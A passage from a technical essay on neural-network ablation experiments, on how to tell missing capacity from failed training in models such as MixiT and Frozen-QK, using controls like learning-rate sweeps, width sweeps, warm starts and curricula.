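The method cannot be used without changes on MixiT, which has no attention scores. Adding the pattern to its mixing matrix would replace the random weights that define the model. For recall, the correct position also varies with the input, so the added pattern would have to vary too. That would restore the ability that the ablation removed, and success would show only that a network with attention can do recall. Frozen-QK computes scores, so the bias can guide its training, but once the bias is gone, the trainable parts must produce the pattern through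 the frozen matrices.

For MixiT, an experimenter could instead help the MLPs learn their intermediate steps. In the three-layer construction described earlier, the second MLP computes the position of the queried key. The experimenter could add a temporary output that predicts this position from the query's vector, with an extra loss for wrong predictions. Removing the output and its loss restores the original architecture. If the network then solves recall on fresh sequences, that architecture has the capacity for the task.

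### When the network fits its training data but not the rule

A model can also need more training when its training accuracy is already perfect. In 2022, Power and co-authors described how small networks trained on algorithmic tasks could fit their training data, stay near chance on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly generalise. They called this grokking. On an ordinary plateau, by contrast, training and test loss stay high together and fall together. Gopalani and Hu summarise later work that attributes grokking to competition between circuits, delayed learning of useful features, or properties of the softmax. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, weight decay can also cause it.

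More recently, *The emergence of sparse attention* found a similar delay in associative recall. Repeating the queried pair within a sequence made transformers learn up to four times as fast, but with too much repetition they did badly on sequences without it. When the queried key appears at least twice, returning the most frequent value is a good strategy, so the network can do well without learning the lookup. Accuracy on sequences without repetition began to rise late in training, which the paper attributes to the few such sequences that remained in the training data. Longer training might not have helped if the shortcut had worked on every training example.

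A small training set creates the same risk. The 40,000 answers in MixiT's retrieval data amount to about 280,000 bits. In a separate memorisation test, Dong and colleagues measured 2.18 bits per trainable parameter for MixiT. At that rate, about 130,000 parameters could store all the answers, and the retrieval model had more than 25 million. It could therefore have memorised the answers without learning to use the keys, even though Frozen-QK learned a general solution from the same data.

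If the network fails on new sequences, a training accuracy near 100% would show that it had memorised the training sequences, and more sequences or longer training might then help. Training on fresh sequences at every step would rule out memorisation, but the network could still get stuck on a plateau.

### Progress below the accuracy threshold

Accuracy is a poor guide during a plateau because it changes only when the most probable answer changes. For retrieval with $m$ pairs, a more sensitive measure compares the probability of the right value with those of the other values in the sequence:

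$$D=\log p(v_q)-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\ne q}\log p(v_i).$$

Here $v_q$ is the value paired with the queried key, and the other $v_i$ are the values in the remaining pairs. If the experimenter chooses the queried pair at random, $D$ averages zero for any network that ignores the query, even if its output depends on which values are present. A value of $D$ clearly above zero on fresh sequences shows that the network has started to use the keys. This measure also works for MixiT.

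When the correct attention pattern is known, the experimenter can track how much attention falls on it. In Gopalani and Hu's addition task, this share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, starting before the loss dropped. The experimenter can also track repetition in the outputs and similarity between the vectors at different output positions, neither of which requires knowing the pattern. Early in training, about 80% of outputs were identical to the next one, and the vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Both figures began to fall while the loss was still nearly flat.

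This similarity develops after training starts, so a check before training cannot detect it. The rank collapse that affects some deep networks, by contrast, is present at initialisation. The similarity also occurs in large language models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, Gopalani and Hu measured an average similarity of 0.93 after 150 steps and 0.43 after 600.

Separate losses for different parts of the task can also reveal progress, as with the linear maps that the transformer learned one output at a time. But a run without visible progress may still succeed. In the simplified model of sparse attention, almost nothing measurable happens for most of the plateau.

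### A stopping rule based on the complete model

The complete model provides a scale for deciding how long to wait. The experimenter trains it with several seeds on the same task and records when the slowest run succeeds, say at step $t_{\max}$. The ablated model then gets a budget of

$$k\,t_{\max}$$

steps, where $k$ is the slowdown that the experimenter wants to rule out. The slowest run is a better basis than the average because learning times vary so much between seeds. If $n$ complete runs all succeed, the chance that another would take longer than the slowest of them is $1/(n+1)$, or about 9% for ten runs. An ablated model that learns in the same way but $k$ times as slowly would have the same chance of exceeding its budget.

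Training the ablated model ten times as long as the standard one is a reasonable start. The repaired transformers without skip connections needed about five times as many steps as standard ones, and MLP-Mixer needed 5 to 10 times as many examples as attention on the shape-matching task. An ablated model that has to find a different solution may need even longer.

The rule requires the complete model to succeed on every seed. If some of its runs fail, $t_{\max}$ is unknown, and the experimenter should extend those runs first. In the experiment with digits and clothes, three of the ten standard runs had not succeeded, so a budget based on the slowest of the other seven would have been too small.

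The learning-rate schedule must fit the longer run. If the rate decays to zero after the usual number of steps, extra steps will change nothing. Extra steps may also be useless if the network has reached a region where gradients vanish. Dinc and colleagues found such "no-learning zones" in recurrent networks. After too large an update, the networks gave confident but wrong answers. Very small gradients together with confident errors are a reason to restart at a lower learning rate.

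Using fewer pairs reduces the compute needed for long runs. By the recall formula above, cutting the pairs from 30 to 10 shortens the plateau about twelvefold, although the exponent may differ for an ablated network. The chance floor rises with fewer pairs, so the experimenter must recalculate it.

Dong and colleagues trained the models in their k-hop comparison for 5,000 steps. If the slowest standard transformer had solved the task by step 2,000, then under a tenfold rule, MixiT would have trained for 20,000 steps. If it had still failed, the accurate report would be that MixiT did not learn the task in ten times as many steps as the slowest standard transformer needed.

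## Did the ablation also make the model smaller or narrower?

A network that is too small for its task cannot learn it, however long it trains. An ablation can shrink a network as a side effect, and the experimenter may then blame the missing part for a failure that the smaller size caused. "Size" can mean the total number of weights, the number of trainable weights, the width of the vectors (including the number and dimension of the attention heads), or the computation per token. An ablation can change one of these without changing the others.

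### Counting the weights in one block

In a block of width $d$, the query, key, value and output matrices have $d^2$ weights each. (The output matrix recombines the results of the heads.) The gated MLP that Dong and colleagues use has three matrices between the width $d$ and a hidden size of $4d$, which makes $12d^2$ weights. The block therefore has

$$4d^2+12d^2=16d^2$$

weights. Freezing the queries and keys removes $2d^2$ of them from training, or one eighth, and freezing the MLP removes three quarters. In the table, $H$ is the number of heads and $N$ the number of positions. It ignores embeddings, biases and normalisation, and the last column also ignores the mixing of positions.

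| Block of width $d$ | All weights | Trainable weights | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | $16d^2$ | $16d^2$ | $16d^2$ |
| Frozen-QK | $16d^2$ | $14d^2$ | $16d^2$ |
| Frozen-MLP | $16d^2$ | $4d^2$ | $16d^2$ |
| MixiT | $14d^2+HN^2$ | $14d^2$ | $14d^2$ |
| MLP removed | $4d^2$ | $4d^2$ | $4d^2$ |

Freezing a matrix reduces computation only during training. The backward pass normally does two calculations of about equal size for each matrix, one to send the gradient to earlier layers and one to find the gradient of the matrix itself. Freezing removes the second, which is a third of the training arithmetic for that matrix. For queries and keys, this is about 4% of the block's total, so most of the 24% speed-up that Dong and colleagues measured for Frozen-QK probably came from something else, such as less memory traffic.

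Matching an ablated model to the full one on one quantity usually changes another. Frozen-MLP would need twice the width to have as many trainable weights as the complete block, since $4(2d)^2=16d^2$, and doubling the width would quadruple its total weights and computation. Ndubuaku and colleagues kept the parameter count constant when they removed the MLPs, but they had to increase the number of layers from four to 20.

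### Bits stored per trainable weight

Dong and colleagues tried to correct for the number of trainable weights in a memorisation test. The networks had to learn $512^2=262{,}144$ arbitrary pairs of keys and values. With 512 possible values, each pair holds 9 bits, so the whole list holds about 2.36 million. The measure is

$$\text{bits per parameter}=\frac{9\times512^2\times\text{accuracy}}{\text{trainable parameters}}.$$

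| Model | Trainable parameters | Accuracy | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

One sentence in the paper swaps the figures for Frozen-QK and Frozen-MLP, but the formula gives the values shown here. All four parameter counts fit a two-layer network of width 128 with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. In a network this small, a third of the weights are in the embeddings and unembedding, so freezing the queries and keys removes only 8% of the trainable weights, and freezing the MLPs removes 50%.

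A network with half as many trainable parameters should store about half as much, and dividing by trainable parameters corrects for this. If the ablated models had stored as much per trainable parameter as the standard transformer, Frozen-QK would have reached 92% accuracy and Frozen-MLP 50%. They reached 69% and 19%, so having fewer trainable parameters explains at most 8 of the 31 points that Frozen-QK lost and 50 of the 81 that Frozen-MLP lost. Dong and colleagues interpret the rest as a sign that attention and MLPs work together to memorise.

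The true difference may be larger. The standard transformer memorised the entire list, so 2.98 is the highest figure a network of its size could have reached with this list, and a longer list might have raised it.

The formula also gives too much credit for partial success. Collins and colleagues used a stricter measure for yes-or-no labels, and for $V$ possible values it becomes

$$I=b\left[\log_2V+q\log_2q+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{V-1}\right],$$

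where $b$ is the number of pairs and $q$ the accuracy. This is the least information a network must hold to get a fraction $q$ of an arbitrary list right. By this measure Frozen-QK stored at least 1.92 bits per parameter, MixiT 1.85 and Frozen-MLP only 0.67.

Counting only trainable weights ignores what the frozen ones contribute and treats all trainable weights as equally useful. Two thirds of Frozen-MLP's trainable weights are in the embeddings and unembedding, which seem poorly suited to storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas train only these weights in their random transformer, which scores 4.5% at width 128. That is about 0.4 bits per trainable parameter if the model's vocabulary also had 1,024 tokens.

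Attention weights can store facts too. Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove that one attention layer followed by an MLP can recall every fact if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Frozen-MLP had about 131,000 trainable attention weights, so each would have had to hold 18 bits to store the whole list. Collins and colleagues never measured more than about 6 bits per weight in recurrent networks. We would therefore expect Frozen-MLP to have low accuracy because it had too few attention weights, so its result does not show that attention is unsuited to storage.

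All these figures measure how much the models stored during training, so they are lower bounds on how much the models could store. The four models shared one learning rate and trained for 10,000 steps. If the batch size was between 256 and 1,024, the range Dong and colleagues searched for this task, each pair appeared in training only about 10 to 39 times. In the main comparison, after a search over settings, the standard transformer, Frozen-QK and MixiT all memorised the list perfectly. The MixiT selected by that search had a width of 1,024 and about 31 million trainable weights, 43 times as many as the small MixiT. So fixed mixing does not prevent memorisation, although it may require a larger network.

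### More heads or wider heads

Heads split the network's width between them, so changing their number normally leaves the parameter count the same. Eight heads of dimension 64 and 64 heads of dimension 8 both fill a width of 512. A MixiT with more heads has more random mixing matrices, but no more trainable weights. Dong and colleagues varied the number of heads at width 512 on the balanced parentheses task.

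| Heads | Dimension of each head | MixiT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 77.93% |
| 16 | 32 | 81.68% |
| 64 | 8 | 89.38% |
| 256 | 2 | 91.83% |

They suggest that more heads help because the MLPs can choose from a greater variety of mixtures. The gain shrinks at the highest head count, where each mixture carries only two numbers per position. Other settings mattered about as much as the number of heads. The MixiT selected in the main search had the same width and 64 heads but scored 96.17%, almost seven points more than the 64-head model in this table.

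On decimal addition, MixiT scored 34.70% with 16 heads and a width of 512. The version selected in the main search had the same width but 64 heads, and it scored 100%. The two may also have differed in other settings. Still, someone who had stopped at 16 heads could have concluded that addition needs input-dependent attention.

Complete transformers also have a best number of heads. *SAS* (2025) varied the number from 1 to 96 in language models of width 768. Perplexity was 6.08 with one head, fell to 5.82 with 12, and rose gradually with more. Baherwani and colleagues found that the smallest useful head size depends on the task. At a width of 128, one-dimensional heads were enough for the linear map, but on cellular automata they slowed learning and slightly raised the final loss, probably because they left too little room for information about the rule.

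Frozen queries and keys may need wider heads than trained ones. In the recall construction for Frozen-QK, a matching key scores $\sqrt{d_h}$ standard deviations above the mismatched keys, where $d_h$ is the head dimension. So with 30 pairs, a head of dimension 4 would often pick the wrong key unless several heads combine their results. This suggests that Frozen-QK does better at recall with a few wide heads, while MixiT can gain from many narrow ones. Comparing them with the same number of heads may put one at a disadvantage.

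### How much width random layers need

Training can build new features in an ordinary layer, but in a frozen layer it can use only the features already present in the random weights. According to Zhong and Andreas, a random transformer can learn only mappings that its layers already implement under some encoding of the inputs and outputs. A wider network has more random features for training to use.

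A random transformer can need to be much wider to match a fully trained network. In the memorisation test at width 128, the fully trained network memorised 18 times as much as the random transformer, whose trainable weights grow only in proportion to its width. If each of those weights kept storing the same amount, the random transformer would need a width of about 2,300 to match it. This estimate extrapolates from one width, and the amount stored per weight could well change as the network grows.

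A model can memorise more at a given width when less of it is frozen. MixiT, which trains its value matrices and MLPs, memorised 67% of the list at width 128 and all of it at width 1,024. The width it needs to memorise the whole list is therefore at most 1,024, and probably smaller.

### Equal parameter counts with opposite results

Okpekpe and Orvieto trained Mamba and a transformer with rotary encoding to copy a string. Their test shows how much a comparison can depend on the way the experimenter matches the parameters.

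| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba, deeper | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba, wider | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Mamba has about half as many parameters as a transformer of the same depth and width. Doubling its depth makes up the difference, and so does widening it by 37.5%, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width. Someone who matched the parameters by adding layers would conclude that Mamba can hardly copy, but would find no difference if they added width instead.

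Okpekpe and Orvieto recommend widening recurrent models and deepening transformers. It is less clear why the deeper Mamba failed. Mamba keeps a state for every channel in every layer, and the deeper version had more channels in total (24 layers × 1,024 channels = 24,576, against 12 × 1,408 = 16,896), so a shortage of total memory cannot be the reason. Copying may need enough memory within a single layer, and each layer of the deeper version had fewer channels. The deeper network may also have been harder to train, since Mamba learned to copy only within a narrow range of learning rates.

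In an even more lopsided case from their recall experiments, a two-layer transformer of width 64 solved the hardest version of MQAR, while a one-layer transformer of width 2,048 failed. The one-layer model had 512 times as many weights, excluding embeddings.

### Which quantity to match

The right comparison depends on the claim that the experimenter wants to make.

| Claim about the ablated network | What to hold equal |
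|---|---|
| It loses more than a few trainable weights | Trainable weights, by adding some elsewhere |
| It stores less per weight | Trainable weights, with a list too long for any of the models |
| It passes less information between positions | Width, depth and numerical precision |
| It makes worse use of a training budget | Training computation |
| It cannot do the task at any size | Nothing: this needs a range of sizes |

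For example, widening the MLP's hidden layer from $4d$ to about $4.67d$ restores the $2d^2$ trainable weights that Frozen-QK loses. If the model's score does not change, the loss of trainable weights was not the problem. Removing a part requires more care than freezing it, because removal also reduces the total number of weights and the amount of computation.

A successful run proves capacity without any of these matches, even if the complete network was half the size of the ablated one.

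### Reading a width sweep

A single matched pair shows how two networks compare at one size, but not whether the weaker one would succeed at another. A width sweep tests this by training the ablated network at several widths, usually doubling the width each time. The best learning rate can change with width, so it has to be searched for separately at each one.

In one such sweep, Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs. The smallest width that solved the task was 64 for Mamba and 1,024 for Hyena. Attention failed at every width up to 2,048. At a shared width of 512, Hyena and attention would both have counted as failures, but only Hyena's failure was due to insufficient width. Attention's performance stayed at its floor as the width grew 32-fold, which suggests another cause. Adding a convolution on the keys or values fixed the problem, as described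 earlier.

The attention network's loss dropped suddenly during training, though its accuracy barely moved. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that training was pushing the network toward an induction head that a single layer cannot use. The network may instead have just learned to guess among the values in the sequence, which would greatly reduce the loss but, with 16 pairs, raise accuracy only to about 6%.

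The test is more informative if the experimenter also varies the load to find the largest number of pairs the network can handle at each width. If width is the limit, this number should rise as the network gets wider. Under the counting bound for fixed mixing, it can grow at most in proportion to width. Nichani and colleagues found that fact storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the number of stored facts should grow faster, roughly with the square of the width.

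Failed training can also produce a threshold that moves with the load. Longer lists take longer to learn, so a fixed number of steps also limits how many pairs a model can learn. According to the formula for the recall plateau, training a complete transformer for ten times as many steps should raise that number by a factor of about 2.8. If the ablated network's threshold rises with longer training at the same width, the earlier threshold was not a size limit. Similarly, a finer learning-rate search lowered the width that Mamba seemed to need.

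Dong and colleagues tried only two widths for MixiT on retrieval, 512 and 1,024. They varied the number of key-value pairs only at width 1,024, where MixiT's accuracy fell quickly as the number rose. Frozen-QK stayed accurate with many more pairs, but its accuracy declined before that of Frozen-MLP and the standard transformer did. Because these results cover only one width, they cannot show whether a wider MixiT would handle more pairs.

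Sweeping the width from 256 to 4,096 would test this. MixiT's random mixing weights shrink as the network widens, so the sweep should hold their scale constant. Otherwise, a wider network would also pass less signal between positions. If MixiT then stays at the floor at every width, even with only two pairs, a lack of width probably does not explain its failure.

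## Which controls separate the causes, and in what order?

No single control separates missing capacity from failed training in every case. The quickest controls, which check the data generator and the chance floor, should come first because an error in either would invalidate every later run. If the ablated network solves the task on fresh inputs at any step, it has the capacity, and the remaining controls only measure how easily training finds a solution.

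| Control | Favours missing capacity | Favours failed training | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete model in the same pipeline | It solves the task on every seed (weak) | It fails on some seeds too | Whether the recipe suits the ablated model |
| 2. Chance floor | The score stays exactly at the floor (weak) | The score is below a guess that the network could make | Why it learned nothing more |
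| 3. Training and test accuracy | Both are at the floor (weak) | Training accuracy is high and test accuracy low | Whether more data would help |
| 4. Measurements at initialisation | Signals and gradients look healthy (weak) | Better starting values rescue the network | Faults that develop later |
| 5. Learning-rate sweep | Every rate fails, up to divergence | Some rate works, or the best is at the edge of the grid | Ranges narrower than the grid spacing |
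| 6. Seeds | Many seeds all fail | One seed succeeds | Solve rates below about $3/n$ for $n$ seeds |
| 7. Longer training | The loss stays flat far beyond the slowest complete run | The loss drops late | Even longer plateaus |
| 8. Width and load sweeps | The solvable load grows with width but not with training time | The solvable load grows with training time | Faults common to all sizes |
| 9. Existence or impossibility proof | A proof rules out every setting of the weights | Working weights exist | How often training finds them |
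| 10. Warm start | None, since the starting weights already work | Training returns to the solution only from nearby | Why random starts miss it |
| 11. Gradual removal | Accuracy collapses however slowly the part goes (weak) | The network still works without the part | Solutions unlike the complete model's |
| 12. Curriculum | Progress stops at a load that grows only with width | The network ends up solving the hard cases | Other curricula |

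Only an impossibility proof can establish missing capacity. The other entries in the second column make it more likely, and together they are stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

Training the complete model is also a way to check the data. Dong and colleagues' standard transformer scored 100% on retrieval. They describe drawing the keys independently, but then the queried key would occur twice in about a tenth of the sequences, and no network could reliably return the right value for those. Given the perfect score, their program must avoid repeated keys or follow a fixed rule for them.

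A complete model can also fail for lack of tuning. Çakar and Pehlevan trained several transformers with 400 million parameters on k-hop questions, using the same schedule for all. Two scored about 26% on 16 hops, roughly chance. Both mastered the task at a higher learning rate but became worse at other tasks.

### Starting near a known solution

Besides proving capacity, weights from a construction or from distillation can help to show why ordinary training fails. Let $\theta^*$ be the working weights and $\theta_0$ an ordinary random start. The experimenter trains from

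$$\theta(s)=(1-s)\,\theta^*+s\,\theta_0$$

for several values of $s$. Training begins at the solution when $s=0$ and is an ordinary run when $s=1$. The frozen weights stay the same throughout, because the solution was made for them.

The share of successful runs at each $s$ shows how close to the solution training has to start. If runs fail even at $s=0.01$, the solution probably lies in a narrow valley, as it does for parity on long strings. If most runs succeed at $s=0.8$, a different initialisation or more seeds may be enough. If a run starts at the solution ($s=0$) and moves away from it, that suggests a problem with the training recipe, such as too high a learning rate or too much weight decay.

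In an early test of this kind, *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) perturbed good starting weights and finished solutions of a minimal network, then trained it again. Adding random numbers of up to 0.25 to the weights made about 36% of the networks fail. Flipping the sign of a single weight in a finished solution made about 90% fail. By contrast, the solutions of a small attention model in *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) hardly moved when training resumed with all weights free. That test added noise of only 0.001, so it shows that the solutions are stable but not how far from them training could start and still succeed.

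A warm start can help even when the starting weights don't already solve the task. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) changed only the starting values of Mamba. They made its memory decay very slowly, so that each layer began close to a simple form of attention. A four-layer Mamba then learned to copy strings within a few hundred steps, compared with tens of thousands in earlier work. It copied with reasonable accuracy even at twice the training length. An ordinary Mamba can hold the same final weights, so the experiment also shows that it has the capacity for this task.

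### Removing a part from a trained model

The experimenter can also train the complete model first, then remove the part and continue training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) did this with rotary position encoding. It compared three language models, each trained for 16,000 steps. One kept the encoding throughout, one never had it, and one had it removed after 14,000 steps. The third model's loss matched the first's and was lower than the second's.

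So a decoder without position encoding could reach the lower loss, but training from scratch did not reach it in the same number of steps. Gelberg and colleagues trace the difference to the start of training. Without the encoding, the gradients that would train a head to attend to the current or previous token were much smaller, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They attribute this to token vectors that start out nearly equal, which leaves the queries and keys with little gradient, as in rank collapse.

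As in distillation, the result counts only if the final network has exactly the ablated architecture. The recipe sometimes breaks this condition. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes the same removal for a 120-billion-parameter model, reports that the recipe adds query and key normalisation when the learning rate is high.

For MixiT, the experimenter could train with the mixture

$$\alpha A(h)+(1-\alpha)M,$$

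where $A(h)$ is ordinary attention and $M$ the fixed random matrix, and lower $\alpha$ from 1 to 0. Dong and colleagues suggest gradual unfreezing as future work, but that runs in the opposite direction. It ends with a complete transformer, so its success would say nothing about the frozen one.

### The orthogonalised read

In *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) studied gradual removal in the mLSTM, a recurrent network. The mLSTM stores a key-value pair by adding the product of the two vectors to a matrix $C$, and reads by multiplying $C$ by a query. The task was associative recall, with distractors making up 80% of the tokens. The network also writes the distractors into $C$, and a few directions of the matrix soon dominate the rest.

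Tambde (2026) proposed orthogonalising $C$ at every read, which makes its directions more equal in strength and adds no trainable weights. Aquino-Michaels tested this on a network with 78,000 parameters. Runs typically either stayed near 3% accuracy or rose sharply above 90%. The table shows how many seeds solved the task with a vocabulary of 80.

| Learning-rate schedule | Steps | Ordinary read | Orthogonalised read |
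|---|---|---|---|
| Decays to zero by step 2,000 (original) | 2,000 | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Constant | 2,000 | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Decays to zero by step 4,000 | 4,000 | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Constant | 12,000 | 14 of 16 | not run |

Under the original schedule, orthogonalisation triples the number of successes. But that schedule also stops runs that would have learned a little later. With the slower decay, the ordinary network had solved the task on 11 seeds by step 2,000. An orthogonalised step takes about six times as long as an ordinary one, so 2,000 orthogonalised steps take about as long as 12,000 ordinary ones. Given equal training time, the ordinary network did at least as well.

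The comparison also depended on batch size. With a vocabulary of 96 and the original schedule, neither network solved the task at a batch size of 16. At 64, the ordinary network solved it on one of eight seeds and the orthogonalised network on five. Someone who used only the smaller batch would have concluded that orthogonalisation has no effect.

Aquino-Michaels fitted a formula to the chance per step that a run leaves the plateau. For the ordinary network with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, this chance is roughly proportional to

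$$\eta^{3.0}\left(\frac{\eta^2}{B}\right)^{-1.65}.$$

The second factor measures gradient noise, the random variation between batches. Larger steps help the network leave the plateau, but they also add noise, and the two effects nearly cancel. Doubling the batch size at a constant learning rate makes the network about three times as likely to leave the plateau at each step. The formula excludes runs that became unstable, which happened often at high learning rates.

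After training, Aquino-Michaels removed the orthogonalisation from nine successful networks. Seven still solved the task, and mean accuracy over the nine fell from 97% to 88%. Adding it to failed ordinary networks rescued none of the 12 at chance. Removing it gradually while training continued worked better. The removal began once a run had reached 80% accuracy and took 500 steps. Thirteen of 16 seeds ended as ordinary mLSTMs with a mean accuracy of 99.6%. With the vocabulary of 96, seven of eight seeds did so. The ordinary network therefore has the capacity for both versions of the task, and its earlier failures came from training.

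The failed networks had also learned to write many of the key-value pairs, but not to read them. Aquino-Michaels trained a linear decoder to find a value from $C$ and the stored key. It was right about 52% of the time on new sequences, but only 5% of the time when given the wrong key.

Repairing a visible fault did not always help. A different rule for writing kept about ten directions of $C$ in use instead of three, but only two of 16 seeds succeeded. An experimenter who measured the loss of directions without repairing it could easily have mistaken it for the cause of failure.

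### Learning rate, load and a recall wall

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares recurrent networks whose memories all hold 1,024 numbers. The table gives recall accuracy for 32 pairs, first at a shared learning rate and then at each network's best one.

| Network | Shared rate | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
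| Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Mamba-2, official implementation | 0.867 | 0.955 |
| Gated DeltaNet without the convolution | 0.518 | 0.870 |
| Simplified Mamba-2 without its convolution | 0.151 | 0.172 |

Tuning reduced the gap between the first two networks from 0.10 to 0.045. Both did best at a learning rate of 0.003, so the problem was that the original shared rate suited neither. The gap also shrank because the better network's accuracy could not exceed 100%, so a heavier load might have widened the gap again.

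Boesch and Wee treat a gradual drop in accuracy as load increases as the sign of a capacity limit. At the shared learning rate and with three seeds, Gated DeltaNet without the convolution scored 1.000 with 8 pairs, 0.970 with 16 and 0.446 with 32. But a better learning rate raised its accuracy on 32 pairs to 0.870, so training caused much of that decline. The last network in the table is a better candidate for missing capacity, because tuning barely helped it. Every network solved every load at a width of 128, which is consistent with a size limit but could also mean that wider networks train more easily.

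A second task produced a sudden failure, which Boesch and Wee call a wall. The input held only four pairs, followed by distractors and a query. All 45 runs of three recurrent designs scored between 0.014 and 0.023, whether the sequence had 64 tokens or 256. Two-layer attention scored 1.000. Guessing among the four values would have scored about 0.25, and the recurrent networks had not learned to do even that, so a shortage of memory is unlikely to explain the failure.

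Boesch and Wee got the model to learn the task with a training curriculum, without changing the architecture. During training, they varied the distance between the pairs and the query from adjacent to the full length, and they always tested at the full length. Accuracy rose from 0.021 to 1.000 in the best runs, and seven of ten seeds succeeded. When they asked several questions per sequence without varying the distance, one seed of ten succeeded.

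Longer sequences needed a more careful curriculum. At 256 tokens, varying the distance evenly failed in all nine runs, while increasing it step by step succeeded in four of five. At 512 tokens, increasing the distance on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, but increasing it only while accuracy stayed above 0.6 succeeded in all six. A curriculum that fails may therefore only have increased the distance too fast.

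There is also a theoretical case for curricula in transformers. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a task that chains $k$ lookups among $N$ items, which a transformer with about $\log k$ layers can do. When trained only on the final answers, a learner that uses only averages over the data and a practical amount of computation needs a number of examples that grows as $N$ to a power proportional to $k$. If the chains start at length one and double at each stage, a number of examples polynomial in $Nk$ is enough.

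### What carries over to transformers

In both recurrent studies, all the pairs overlap in one memory, which distractors can corrupt. An ordinary transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it has no direct equivalent of the distractor wall. MixiT also keeps separate vectors, but the query position receives them only as fixed sums, in which the pairs overlap.

The decoding test suits MixiT. The experimenter would train a small decoder to predict the value from two inputs, the vector at the query position and the queried key. As a control, the decoder would be given a wrong key. If the decoder succeeds where MixiT fails, the information reaches the query position and the later layers have not learned to use it. A very large decoder could perform the whole lookup itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about a network of MixiT's size.

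The measured effects may differ in transformers, where a curriculum can do harm. In Boesch and Wee's task, attention with trained position vectors was perfect when the pairs stayed in place. It failed on all five seeds under the distance curriculum, which moved the pairs, while attention with rotary encoding succeeded on six of ten. MixiT's mixing weights are also tied to positions, so its curriculum should keep the query in place.

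### The controls on MixiT and a plan for the rest

| Control | What Dong and colleagues did for retrieval |
|---|---|
| Complete model | Trained it in the same pipeline |
| Chance floor | Reported none |
| Training accuracy | Reported none |
| Initialisation | Proved stability, but did not measure how much of each pair reaches the query |
| Learning rate | Tried three and selected the lowest |
| Seeds | Gave no number |
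| Longer training | Gave no training length |
| Width and load | Tried two widths, and varied the load at one |
| Proof | Gave an impossibility argument that leaves out the MLPs |
| Warm start, gradual removal, curriculum | Reported none |

The plan below fills these gaps. It uses four-layer transformers and 32-bit numbers, which are enough for the three-layer construction described earlier. Every seed gets new mixing matrices, with the same scale at every width. The learning rate stays constant after warm-up, so that decay cannot prevent learning in runs that would have learned late.

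Training should use fresh sequences. On k-hop, Çakar and Pehlevan's bounded-memory transformer came within 0.1 points of an ordinary one when trained on fresh data, but fell 24 points behind when trained on a fixed set. MixiT's fixed set of 40,000 sequences may have put it at a similar disadvantage. The sequences should also contain no repeated keys or values, so that the construction can answer all of them and the floor is exactly one over the number of pairs.

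A standard run has 10,000 steps, each with 1,024 sequences. At width 1,024 that takes about $2.2\times10^{17}$ operations, or two hours on a GPU that sustains $3\times10^{13}$ per second. The seven learning rates range from 0.00002 to 0.00128, each double the previous one, and the three widths are 512, 1,024 and 2,048.

| Step | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transformer: 7 rates, then 10 seeds at the best one | 17 | 40 |
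| MixiT with two pairs: 7 rates × 10 seeds | 70 | 12 |
| MixiT with up to 30 pairs: 7 rates × 10 seeds × 3 widths | 210 | 750 |
| Ten times as many steps: 10 seeds | 10 | 200 |
| Curriculum and gradual removal: 10 seeds each, 20,000 steps | 20 | 90 |
| Warm starts: 5 values of $s$ × 10 seeds, 1,000 steps | 50 | 10 |

The total is about 1,100 GPU-hours. Anyone interested only in capacity should try the last two rows before the large grid, because one success there would settle the question with about a tenth of the compute. The warm starts need working weights, so someone would first have to adapt the construction to MixiT's normalisation and gated MLPs.

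In the curriculum, the query stays at the last position and blank symbols fill the unused places. The number of pairs rises only when accuracy reaches the midpoint between guessing and 100%, which is 75% for two pairs and 55% for ten. A fixed threshold of 60% would be barely above guessing for two pairs.

If all 210 runs in the grid fail, they put a much tighter upper bound on the average solve rate across the grid than on the solve rate at any single combination of learning rate and width, because each combination has only ten seeds.

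### How strongly to word the claim

| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| A few failures under one recipe | "MixiT did not learn retrieval with these settings." |
| The whole grid and the longer runs fail, and the complete model succeeds | "MixiT did not learn retrieval in 220 runs across seven learning rates and three widths." |
| The solvable number of pairs also grows with width but not with training time | "MixiT's size probably limits how many pairs it can retrieve." |
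| Only a warm start, gradual removal or a curriculum succeeds | "MixiT can do retrieval at this size, but ordinary training did not find a solution." |
| A proof covers the MLPs, the size and the precision | "No MixiT of this size can do retrieval." |

Dong and colleagues write that MixiT is "unable to solve these tasks". Their experiments support the first wording in the table. Even the last wording would not show that retrieval needs input-dependent attention, because a larger network or another form of fixed mixing might still perform retrieval.
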